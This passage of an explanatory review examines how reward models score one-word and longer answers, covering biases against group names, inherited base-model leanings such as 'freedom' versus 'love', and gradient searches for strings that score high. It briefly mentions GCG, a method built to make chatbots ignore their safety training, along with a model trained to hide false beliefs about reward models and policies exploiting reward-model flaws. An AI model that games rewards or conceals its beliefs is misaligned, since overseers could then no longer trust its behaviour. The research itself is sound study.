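The table's two Skywork models built on Gemma 2 are successive versions of one model. Skywork says it removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts from the later version's training data. Between the two versions, the mean token score rose from −30.4 to −9.3 and the variance fell from 12.0 to 1.0. The data change may not be the only cause.

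### How far the models agree

Christian and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Across all possible pairs of tokens, τ is the share that two reward models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.5 means that the two models order 75% of pairs the same way.

All the reward models' rankings correlated positively with each other, but some pairs agreed much more than others. Models tended to agree more if they had the same base model, the same developer or a similar number of parameters. To separate these influences, the researchers used a regression to test how well four measures predicted τ for each pair of models: whether they had the same base model, whether they had the same developer, how similar they were in size, and how similar they were in RewardBench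 rank. They calculated similarity in size as 1 / (1 + the difference in parameter count), and similarity in rank in the same way.

Each measure predicted τ on its own. When all four were included in one regression, only similarity in RewardBench rank was clearly significant, and base model was borderline (p < 0.10). A stepwise procedure, which adds and removes measures to find the best combination, kept these two. Together they explained 80% of the variance, with coefficients of 0.69 for benchmark rank and 0.05 for base model. The researchers conclude that the base model affects token rankings beyond what the benchmark captures.

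This regression only weakly supports that conclusion. The models ranked 2, 3 and 5 are all 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, and the six ranked from 10 to 20 are all Llama models. Models close on the leaderboard therefore nearly always share a base model and are often similar in size, and ten models are too few to separate the effects of rank, base model and size. The 45 pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in nine of them.

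The regression may also have a technical problem. The paper describes running it on the flattened matrix of correlations and doesn't mention removing the diagonal, which compares each model with itself. On the diagonal, τ and all four similarity measures equal 1. If those entries stayed in, they would inflate the fit and favor benchmark rank in particular. Two different models can have a similarity of 1 in base model, developer or size, but never more than 0.5 in rank, so rank best distinguishes the diagonal from the other entries.

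The 2026 paper gives a simpler figure from the same data, with the base model alone accounting for 27% of the variance. It also tests the base model's effect with controlled experiments, which provide much better evidence.

### The best thing and the worst thing

Christian and colleagues repeated the search with two more prompts, which asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Replacing "greatest" with "best" made little difference. Many tokens that scored high on one of the two new prompts scored low on the other, as they would if reward models treated "worst" as simply the opposite of "best". But many others scored low on both, and a few scored high on both.

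One way to understand this is to split each token's scores into two parts:

s_best = g + d and s_worst = g − d.

Here g is how acceptable the token is as an answer to either question, and d is how much better it suits "best" than "worst". Adding the two scores gives 2g, and subtracting them gives 2d. The researchers ranked tokens by both the sum and the difference. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would not change either ranking, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect them.

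For all ten reward models, the ranking by difference clearly separates good things from bad ones. Words such as "joy", "happiness", "kindness" and, for two models, "pizza" are at one end, and words for war, cancer, murder and abuse are at the other.

The odd results are in the ranking by summed score. For nine of the ten models, the top token was a noncommittal word such as "subjective", "depends", "disputed", "opinion" or "impossible". These are defensible replies to a silly question, but they don't answer it. For the tenth model, which also gave a high score to the end-of-text marker, "EXISTS" came first and "Belgium" fifth. The lowest sums went to code, slurs, sexual terms and names for groups of people.

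A policy's reward is the score for the prompt it gets, and that score includes both g and d. Subtracting the scores makes a reward model look more reasonable, but training would still reward whatever is strange in g.

The researchers also examined how scores depend on a word's emotional tone, using two published word lists. One labels words as positive or negative, and the other rates them from −5 to 5. On the "greatest" prompt, positive words scored higher, as expected. Scores also rose more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. The "best" prompt gave the same result in nine. For "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models.

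Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people. In one experiment, people chose between an exciting holiday with many good and bad features and a plainer one with few of either. They tended to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

The resemblance may be superficial. For the question about the worst thing ever, "nice" and "wonderful" are both wrong answers, so there's no reason for a reward model to distinguish carefully between them, as there is for "annoyance" and "genocide". A reward model that distinguished most carefully among the plausible answers would produce the same pattern without any bias.

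The researchers also suggest that asking labelers which response is better, instead of which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. The Bradley-Terry loss treats choosing the better of two responses the same as rejecting the worse one, so the wording would matter only if it changed which response people preferred. The holiday experiment suggests that it might, and a developer could test this by asking labelers both questions about the same pairs.

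### Common words

The researchers next tested whether common words score higher, using word frequencies from a large collection of written and spoken British English. They regressed scores on log frequency, then repeated the analysis controlling for emotional tone, because positive words are more common in English. The table shows how many of the ten models scored common words significantly higher.

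| Prompt | Without the control | With the control for tone |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing" | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues call this a "mere-exposure effect", after people's tendency to like things more once they have seen them often. They emphasize that it survived the control and became more pronounced for the negative prompt, but the effect mostly disappeared for "best". The scores for "best" and "greatest" were very similar, so the difference between two models and five suggests that many of these effects are close to the threshold of significance. The evidence is convincing only for "worst".

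Their explanation is that the reward model keeps some of the base model's knowledge of which words are common. They find this surprising, because a reward model should measure qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not how often a word occurs. But labelers may well prefer a familiar word to an obscure one when both would do, so the reward model could have learned a mild preference for common words from their choices. Comparing the same reward model before and after preference training would help separate these explanations.

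If the effect is real, it could add to that of the KL penalty, which already favors words the starting model is likely to produce. The researchers suggest this might contribute to the generic style of many chatbots, but did not test it.

### Comparison with people's rankings

To compare the scores with human judgments, Christian and colleagues used the website EloEverything. Visitors see two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts), with pictures, and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" They can also skip a pair or request more information. The site turns their choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model.

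The dataset contains 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users. The paper gives the number of items as 7,530 in most places and 7,350 in one. The larger number must be right, since each comparison involves two items and only 7,530 items would produce the reported average of 479.4 comparisons per item.

The reward models scored these items as responses to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The search is still exhaustive, but it covers a list of items that people wrote, averaging about two words each, instead of all single tokens. This avoids the problem of meaningless strings.

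The average τ between the models and people was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. Between pairs of models, it averaged 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means that the models ordered about 64% of pairs of items the same way people did, and two models ordered about 78% the same way, on average. The 64% is a kind of preference accuracy, and it is far below the roughly 90% that such models score on RewardBench.

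Much of this gap may have causes other than errors by the reward models. RewardBench pairs usually have a clear right answer, but the question of whether sliced bread is greater than a bike lane does not. People also disagree with each other, and because the dataset has no information about individual users, it's impossible to calculate how well one person's ranking would predict other people's. The users are self-selected and don't represent the general population. They also answered a slightly different question than the models did, with pictures to help them. Some ratings are also very noisy because a few items had appeared in only six comparisons, while "Evolution" had appeared in 3,195.

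A model's rank on RewardBench did not predict its agreement with people. The Spearman correlation, another measure of how similar two rankings are, was lowest, at 0.29, for the model in second place and highest, at 0.54, for the Llama 3B model in 19th place. The other eight models had correlations between 0.33 and 0.40.

People's top five items were the universe, water, information, knowledge and love. Five of the ten models gave their highest score to "Unconditional love", which people ranked 59th. Two others scored "Compassion" or "Imagination" highest, both also in people's top 100. One model gave its highest score to "Sports bra", which people ranked 2,167th, and another to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics that people ranked 3,997th. These last two models were both among the eight that gave their highest single-token score to "love", so a model's top-scoring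 response can be sensible in one set of responses and strange in another.

The researchers say that the models undervalue nature and technology. "Electronics" is a good example, ranking 78th among people and 3,966th among models. The disagreement over "Universe" is mild, since the models' average rank of 320th is still in the top 5% of 7,530 items. The models ranked some items much higher than people did, including the footballer Johan Cruyff and the band BTS. Sexual topics were among those they ranked furthest below people's rankings. "Human sexual activity" was 45th among people and 5,913th among models.

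Christian and colleagues also found closer agreement at the top of the human ranking than at the bottom. The average τ was 0.19 within people's 100 highest-ranked items and 0.08 within the 100 lowest. Most of the models ranked the Holocaust, which people ranked last, substantially higher. The researchers connect this difference in agreement with the skewed token scores, which also vary more at the top.

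The difference between 0.19 and 0.08 is not strong evidence, though. For two unrelated rankings of 100 items, τ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Averaging over ten models reduces this noise only partly, since all ten are compared with the same human ranking and largely agree with each other. The human order at the bottom may also mean little, since it's unclear what it would mean for a reward model to be wrong about which of two atrocities is worse.

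### Names for groups of people

The most troubling result is that some models gave very low scores to words for groups of people. On the "greatest thing" prompt, a word for Black people was among the Gemma 2B model's 22 lowest-scoring tokens, and two words for gay people were among the Llama 3B model's. These were ordinary or dated terms, not only slurs. EloEverything users ranked the item "Black people" about 200th, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Similar words also turned up in the search for longer responses.

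They call the pattern linguistic erasure and suspect it comes from harmlessness training. Hateful text often mentions minority groups, so these mentions may appear disproportionately in the responses that labelers reject. A reward model could then learn to penalize the groups' names along with the hatred. Hate speech detectors have similarly learned to flag harmless sentences because they contained words such as "Muslim".

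The ranking by combined score suggests that the pattern is broader than this. For the Gemma 2B model, 14 of the 20 lowest-scoring tokens name a nationality, race, religion or sexual orientation, including words for Germans and for white people. In other models, "Republicans" and "Democrats" are near the bottom. The reward models may have learned that naming any group of people is a bad answer to such questions. A developer would want that for the question about the worst thing ever. A lowish score is also understandable for the greatest thing ever, because a group's name is an odd reply that might even suggest supremacism, but nothing justifies scoring it below words for murder and torture.

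The researchers offer one piece of evidence that the pattern arises during preference training. They also ranked tokens by how likely Google's Gemma language models were to produce them in reply to the "best" and "worst" prompts. When they combined the two rankings, offensive and taboo words did not cluster at the bottom as they did for the reward models. However, the least probable tokens are mostly irrelevant fragments, which could hide a weaker version of the pattern.

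A more direct test would be to count how often a group's name appears only in the rejected response in the training data, and how often only in the preferred one. If the counts were about equal, harmlessness training would be a less likely cause. Skywork has published the preference dataset used to train its own models and the Gemma 2B model, so this count is possible, and a reader has done the same for web addresses in Anthropic's dataset. Christian and colleagues did not report such a count, and they note that poor documentation of reward models often makes it hard to trace a behavior to a particular developer choice.

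It's also uncertain how far these scores apply to normal conversations. A lone word has no context, and the same word can be appropriate in a history lesson and offensive in a joke. The models give the bare names low scores, but only tests on helpful paragraphs about civil rights would show whether they penalize those too.

### High-scoring answers and likely answers

Christian and colleagues also asked whether they could have learned the same things from the language models themselves. They report that fine-tuned language models tended to favor very common words such as "The" and "A" in reply to the "greatest thing" prompt, but add that other prompts might have made the answers easier to compare.

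Their results for Gemma are more mixed than this suggests. Of the five instruction-tuned Gemma models they list, four had "Love" as the most likely first token and one had "The". A model's most likely answer can therefore be nearly the same as the response the reward model scores highest.

The rankings differ more further down. The Gemma 2B reward model ultimately derives from one of these five language models. That language model's most likely first token was "Love", and the reward model's highest-scoring token, "LOVE", ranked 14th. "Felicity" and "sonder", third and eighth in the reward ranking, were not among the language model's 20 most likely tokens. A policy that started from this language model would rarely produce either word early in training, however high its reward.

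The two rankings also measure different things, because the language model gives the probability that a token starts a response of any length, while the reward model scores that token as the whole response. "The" is a reasonable way to begin "The greatest thing ever is love" but a bad complete answer, so it can have a high probability and a low reward without the two models conflicting.

These results don't show what a policy would do after training. The Gemma language models did not learn from these ten reward models, and Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of them. They write that it remains unclear how the patterns they found would interact with the starting model and the KL penalty.

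## How the base model shapes the highest scores

Two of the reward models in the token search had the same developer and preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model explains this difference. They compared existing reward models on lists of value-laden words, looked for the same contrast in the base models, and then trained their own reward models.

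### Agency and communion

Psychologists use "agency" for concerns about achieving one's own goals and "communion" for concerns about forming and keeping relationships. A published dictionary, the Big Two, lists words for each, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability" for agency and "love", "family" and "friendship" for communion. Many entries are stems such as "achiev*". The researchers wrote out the plausible completions by hand because automatic completion would have turned "win*" into "winter". This gave 963 words, of which 162 were nouns. The researchers say they used only the nouns to compare the existing reward models, but they also report using 263 words in that comparison.

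The prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers combined three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word to make 27 positive prompts. They built 27 negative prompts in the same way, using "worst", "most bad" and "most terrible".

The same ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, scored every word as a complete response to every prompt. For each model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words. They analyzed these medians with a mixed-effects model, a regression that can account for repeated measurements of the same reward model across many prompts.

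On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts, both differences reversed (p < 0.001 for the interaction). The reversal rules out the explanation that one group of models gives higher scores to certain words whatever the prompt.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, though by the usual convention medium starts at 0.5. At this effect size, the two groups of models overlap a lot. If both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

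They also used a second dictionary covering five moral themes. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

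The p-values for these follow-up comparisons probably overstate the evidence. There are only 210 ways to divide ten models into groups of four and six, so a test that shuffles whole models can't produce a p-value below about 0.005. The reported values are below 0.001, so the tests must have shuffled something smaller, presumably combinations of model and prompt. That would count 27 rewordings of one question as independent evidence about a model, which they are not.

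### The ten highest-scoring tokens

The top of the ranking matters more than the median for training a policy. Christian and colleagues listed each model's ten highest-scoring tokens among those in both vocabularies.

| Base model | Communion tokens in the top ten | Agency tokens in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 | 0 |
| Llama | 3.67 | 2.33 |

These are averages over the models in each group. Even the Llama models had more communion tokens than agency tokens, and they ranked the communion tokens higher, with an average rank of 3.75 compared with 6.67. Llama-based reward models therefore differ from Gemma-based ones in ranking agency words near the top, not in favoring agency over communion.

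### A reward implied by two language models

If reward models get this difference from their base models, the base models should show it too. The researchers measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer the same prompts with each of 82 nouns from the Big Two dictionary. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained showed the same contrast, including the reversal on negative prompts. This suggests that the difference existed before any training on instructions or preferences.

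They then expressed the whole difference between two language models as a reward. Their derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective, whose best policy is the starting model tilted towards high reward:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

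Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this equation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method works because the equation's last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

Christian and colleagues apply the equation to two language models that already exist. With π₁ as the starting model and π₂ as the result,

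r₁→₂(x, y) = c(x) + β log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)),

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. This is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. (In the paper's own notation the factor should strictly be 1/β, but any positive factor gives the same ranking.) Nobody actually trained Gemma into Llama, so the implicit reward is only a way of describing how the two differ.

### Why the raw ratio finds junk

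Most tokens are very unlikely answers to any given prompt. Changing an irrelevant fragment's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ has almost no effect on what the model writes, but the difference is large on a logarithmic scale. A ranking by raw log-ratio therefore fills up with tokens that both models would almost never produce as an answer.

The researchers' solution is to multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. If p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

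½(p + q)(log q − log p).

Here is an example with invented probabilities, where the first model is Gemma and the second is Llama.

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | Raw log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |
| Common word | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |

Judged by the raw ratio, the fragment is a far more important difference between the models than the common word. But Llama would produce the fragment only once in a hundred million answers, while it would give the common word in 40% of answers, compared with 5% for Gemma. The common word's weighted score is therefore about ten million times as large as the fragment's.

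To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They checked whether eight candidate measures could recover those words by comparing the copy with the original. When the prompts had the same chat formatting as in training, four measures put all ten words in their top ten. Without that formatting, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with a score weighted by the second model's probability alone. The researchers chose the mixture-weighted score because swapping the two models only reverses its ranking. This was an easy test for a probability-weighted measure, since 50 passes through the training data had made the ten words very likely answers.

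The weighting also has a theoretical drawback. Only the raw log-ratio, up to a constant, is the reward that would turn one model into the other, so training Gemma on the weighted scores would produce some other model.

### Freedom at one end, love at the other

For the "greatest thing" prompt, the token with the highest weighted score in the direction of Llama 3.2 3B was "Freedom", at 0.50. In the direction of Gemma 2 2B, the most extreme token was the asterisks that start bold text, at −0.51, followed by "Love" at −0.39. The ranking covered all 85,517 shared tokens, not a chosen list of words. Some other high-ranking tokens on Llama's side fit the contrast less well. "Friend" was sixth, and the fragment "Har", which may well be the start of "Harmony", was seventh.

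The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons. It was among the highest-scoring tokens in 17, and "Love" was one of the two lowest in all of them. This is good evidence that the contrast is between the model families rather than just two particular models, though all 21 comparisons used the same prompt.

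The gap between the two words also grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. Christian and colleagues take this to mean that the effect gets stronger in larger models, but larger models may simply be more certain of their favorite answer. That would lower their probability for the other word, which raises the weighted score even if the probability was already tiny. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 30% of the time. If Gemma's probability for the word falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the score rises from 0.86 to 1.55. Something like this must have happened in the published comparisons with Llama 3.2 3B, where the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 with the smallest Gemma model to 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probability was the same each time, so the increase came entirely from a drop in Gemma's probability.

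Formatting affects the scores too. The smallest Gemma model seems to have put much of its probability on starting with bold text, which left less for "Love" as the first token. The larger models put almost no probability on bold text, and "Love" became more extreme.

### Which extremes count

Weighting by probability is right for comparing two models' current outputs, but it can hide differences that matter for other purposes. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning and deliberately leaves out the weighting. At each position in a set of ordinary web texts, it lists the tokens whose raw scores rose most, then counts how often each token is listed. The recommended settings cover 30,000 positions, and counting over so many contexts removes much of the noise that makes a single raw ratio unreliable. It also helps that one model is a modified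 copy of the other.

They tried this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models favor, and then trained to hide them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. These signals appeared even in text unrelated to recipes, where the model was presumably very unlikely to write "chocolate", so a probability-weighted score would have ranked them far lower.

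The same problem arises when looking for flaws that a policy might exploit. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million under one model and one in 10,000 under the other. Its weighted score is about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of the score of the 15th token on Llama's list. But if the second model is the starting policy, a training run as long as those of Lyu and colleagues would sample the token several times, and a high enough reward could then make it common. A weighted search can therefore miss rare responses that a policy will soon learn to repeat.

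### Training from different base models

The existing reward models differed in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. Each run used either Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs or a subset of Unified Feedback with about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs. Every run made two passes through its data.

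The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the model's entire vocabulary. In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models on agency and communion words was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints as the models moved towards each other, then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy".

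More data reduced the final gap, and the choice of dataset made little difference. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama takes about 100,000 pairs or more. However, every run made two passes over its data with the same batch size, so the run with 106,000 pairs also had about eight times as many training steps as the one with 13,000. The flattening of the Skywork curve suggests that extra steps alone don't close the gap, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more steps.

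Two other cases make it less likely that 100,000 pairs is a general threshold. In one, reward models trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favored communion words even more strongly than the Gemma ones. With the Skywork data, the gap didn't narrow during training and may have widened, and the difference between the Qwen and Llama models remained at the largest amount of data.

The other case is Ray2333's Gemma and Llama reward models, which produced the contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom". Their training data included more than 630,000 pairs, yet the gap between the models remained large. Their developer kept the part of the base model that predicts the next token and used a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss, to preserve the network's ability to generate text. This may also have preserved the base model's leanings. The researchers say more targeted experiments are needed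 to find out.

A reward model can inherit such tendencies from its base model even though its scoring layer starts with random weights. That layer takes as input the internal state that the base model computes. Preference data contains few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the score of "freedom" depends on which other responses have similar internal states, and the base model largely determines that. This explanation is plausible but untested. Christian and colleagues say that finding the mechanism would require tools for examining the network's internals.

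The controlled runs also show how much the highest-scoring token can vary between base models. After the Skywork training, it was "Wonder" for the Gemma model and "groot" for the Llama model, with "LOVE" second. For the Qwen model it was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", which is common in software licenses. The medians over the word lists changed gradually and made sense, but two of the three top tokens were poor answers. The researchers appear to have trained each configuration only once, so it is unknown whether another random seed would produce the same top tokens.

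A reward model's abilities also depend on its base model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models and found that the choice of base overwhelmingly determined performance in some domains. In mathematics, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion.

### Does the difference reach a policy?

Christian and colleagues write that the bias "manifests in meaningful differences in downstream LLM behavior". They infer this from the list of top-ten tokens, reasoning that a policy will come to reflect whatever scores highest. But the claim is a prediction, because they did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

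The prediction depends on the size of the score gaps, which rankings leave out. Ray2333's Llama model scored "freedom" 0.11 above "LOVE". With β at 0.1, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of "freedom" against "LOVE" by about 3, so a policy initially 20 times as likely to say "LOVE" would still usually choose it. The same reward model scored "freedom" 1.08 above lowercase "love", which multiplies the odds of "freedom" against "love" by about 49,000. The policy's preference between the two words could therefore depend on capitalization.

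Scores for single words may also be a poor guide to scores for full responses. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) used one-word responses to study how reward models score African American English. Words found only in the African American English versions of the test material scored higher than words found only in the standard versions. But on full reasoning problems, the reward models often penalized the dialect, though this varied by task and model. Similarly, a reward model that scores the word "freedom" highly might not give high scores to essays in praise of independence.

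The closest experiment with trained policies varied the policy's base model instead of the reward model's. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each on two preference datasets and with both DPO and PPO. They asked the policies what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight the answers gave to being informative and to being kind. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training, but the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted and seemed to matter more than the choice of dataset or algorithm.

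This result only partly supports the prediction. It fits the general idea that preference training doesn't erase a base model's leanings, but it also means that a reward model's leanings would have to compete with the policy's own. On one measure, how informative the speaker wants to seem, all four PPO policies ended near the same value, while the DPO policies still differed. Every PPO run used the same reward model, RLHFlow's Llama-based one from the token search, which may have made the policies more alike, but other differences between PPO and DPO could also explain the result.

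There is also evidence that later training matters a great deal. *where do llm values come from* tracks the values that one open model, Olmo 3 7B, expressed in its answers at each stage of training. They changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Christian and colleagues conclude that safety and alignment "must begin at pretraining". Their experiments show that the base model leaves a lasting trace in reward models, which can be true even if later stages change a model's values more. They don't show that this trace outweighs all other influences.

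A direct test would train copies of one policy against a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model and compare the results. *BiasReducer* (2026) has a suitable design. Each pair of GRPO runs used the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule, and differed only in whether the reward model's scoring layer was the original or an edited version meant to reduce bias. Reward models from different families are harder to swap because their vocabularies differ. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by using only reward models with the same tokenizer as their policy, which ruled out Gemma. But a program can decode each response to text and retokenize it for the reward model, and the reward models from the controlled runs are public.

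## Searching for longer responses with gradients

Scoring every possible response becomes impractical after one or two tokens. A computer that scores 10,000 short responses a second would need 13 seconds for the 128,000 single tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary, 19 days for the roughly 16 billion two-token strings, and more than 6,600 years for the three-token strings. With Gemma's larger vocabulary, the two-token strings would take 76 days.

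Researchers looking for longer optima and pessima can score only a tiny share of the possible strings, so they have to choose carefully which ones. Christian and colleagues chose them with GCG, a method other researchers introduced in 2023 to find strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. GCG needs the network's weights, so it works on public reward models but not on ones a company keeps private.

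### How GCG changes a string

GCG starts from an arbitrary string, such as "x x x", and replaces one token at a time. The number of tokens never changes.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers stored as one row of a large table. Looking up a row has no gradient. But as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, the lookup is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token, and multiplication does have a gradient. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the vector at some position, v_a is the current token's vector and v_b is another token's, then swapping a for b should change the score by about

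g · (v_b − v_a).

A three-token response has 768,000 possible swaps with the Gemma vocabulary. Calculating the gradient once gives an estimate for all of them.

These estimates are rough because they assume the score changes linearly between two vectors that may be far apart. GCG uses them only to make a shortlist of the most promising swaps. It draws some swaps at random from the shortlist, scores each resulting string with the reward model, moves to the best string and repeats. Here is one step with invented numbers.

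| Swap | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Second token becomes "LIFE" | +4.0 | +0.6 |
| Third token becomes "groot" | +3.2 | −1.5 |
| First token becomes "**" | +2.1 | +3.4 |

The search would choose the third swap, although its estimate was the lowest. To find a pessimum, it looks for the largest decreases instead.

Christian and colleagues changed GCG's goal from producing a target text to reaching a high or low reward. They also added published improvements that keep the search from repeatedly returning to the same candidates. They found this especially important for strings of two to five tokens.

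### Relaxing tokens to continuous vectors

Another approach is to adjust the vectors directly, following the gradient to whatever vectors score highest, and then replace each one with the nearest real token. But the best vectors usually don't correspond to any token. A point halfway between "love" and "freedom" might score 12 even if the two words score only 4 and 3, and replacing it with a real token would lose most of the gain.

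*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reviews earlier attempts to find inputs that strongly activate parts of a language model. One method optimizes vectors and then replaces them with the nearest tokens, but those tokens could produce low activations. Another version uses a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually concentrates the weight on one token. It failed on BERT, a language model from 2018, but had moderate success on smaller models.

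GCG avoids this problem because every string it scores consists of real tokens. A bad gradient estimate wastes an evaluation on a poor candidate, but it can't make the final score wrong.

### Longer strings for one reward model

Christian and colleagues ran GCG on the Gemma 2B reward model from their token search, first looking for two- and three-token responses to the same one-word prompts. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the highest-scoring string was "** LIFE.", at 9.45, followed by "** LOVE **", at 9.05. The best single token had scored 4.59. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that more than 99% of labelers would prefer "** LIFE." to that token, even though the string is just a word in capitals with a period and an opening bold marker.

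For the "worst thing" prompt, the highest-scoring strings were "** regret" (4.56) and "despair **" (3.40). Both words are negative, which fits the question, but they are far from the worst things imaginable.

Three of the six lowest-scoring strings in the published table combine "Jews" or "jewish" with a fragment of code. Two were responses to the "worst" prompt and one to the "greatest" prompt. The low score for the "greatest" response fits the linguistic erasure seen in the token search. The "worst" responses should score low, but there's no reason for them to score below meaningless code.

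The researchers then dropped the words "in one word" from the prompts and searched for longer responses. These are some of the scores they reached.

| Prompt | Looking for | Starting string | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best thing | Optimum | Row of x's | 9.68 |
| Best thing | Optimum | Sentences saying the answer is subjective | 9.34 |
| Best thing | Pessimum | List of high-scoring words | −16.25 |
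| Best thing | Pessimum | Row of x's | −16.97 |
| Worst thing | Optimum | Sentences saying the answer is subjective | 7.67 |
| Worst thing | Optimum | Row of x's | 7.52 |

The highest-scoring strings are not grammatical. One of them ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Emoji are common in the optima, while the pessima are mostly code fragments and symbols. Even the search that started from high-scoring words, including "LOVE" and "felicity", ended in code.

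Christian and colleagues note that answers stressing subjectivity scored high for both prompts, especially for "worst". They suggest that the reward model may avoid negative sentiment even when a prompt calls for it. The searches that began with sentences about subjectivity are weak evidence for this, since their results may have kept part of the starting text. The search for "worst" that began with x's is more convincing, because it also produced a string containing "Never measurable, debated". The researchers also point out that optima for "worst" scored lower than those for "best", but scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

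The published table gives only the final scores, not the score of the original, readable sentences about subjectivity, so it's hard to tell how much higher the reward model scores the garbled version. Comparing the garbled strings' scores with those of a few good answers to the same prompt would show whether the strings reveal serious defects in the reward model.

### What a local search can establish

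GCG is a local search that changes one token per step, so it can get stuck at a string that no single-token swap improves, even if a very different string scores much higher.

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG to work on several strings at once and used it to maximize the activation of one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model. They ran the search 60 times from different random strings of 12 tokens, scoring 76,800 candidates in each run. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best. Activations above 5 came almost only from phrases such as "for example", while many other things produced lower activations. Someone who ran only the worst search could easily have missed the neuron's main role.

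Cardoso and colleagues had similar trouble with GCG when they searched for text that activates features of Gemma 2 2B. Whether they found a strongly activating string depended heavily on the starting string. Their own method, ADAPT, builds several groups of promising strings from likely next tokens, then improves each group separately. It consistently found stronger activations than GCG. Christian and colleagues searched a reward model that is also based on Gemma 2 2B, so a better algorithm might well find higher scores in that model.

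The score of "** LIFE." is therefore a lower bound on the maximum score for three-token responses to that prompt, and the true maximum could be 10 or 20. Even if a search finds nothing alarming, the strings it didn't score could still include something alarming. Repeating the search improves the chance of finding the maximum, but we can't calculate by how much because we don't know the probability q that a single run finds it. The probability that all n runs miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

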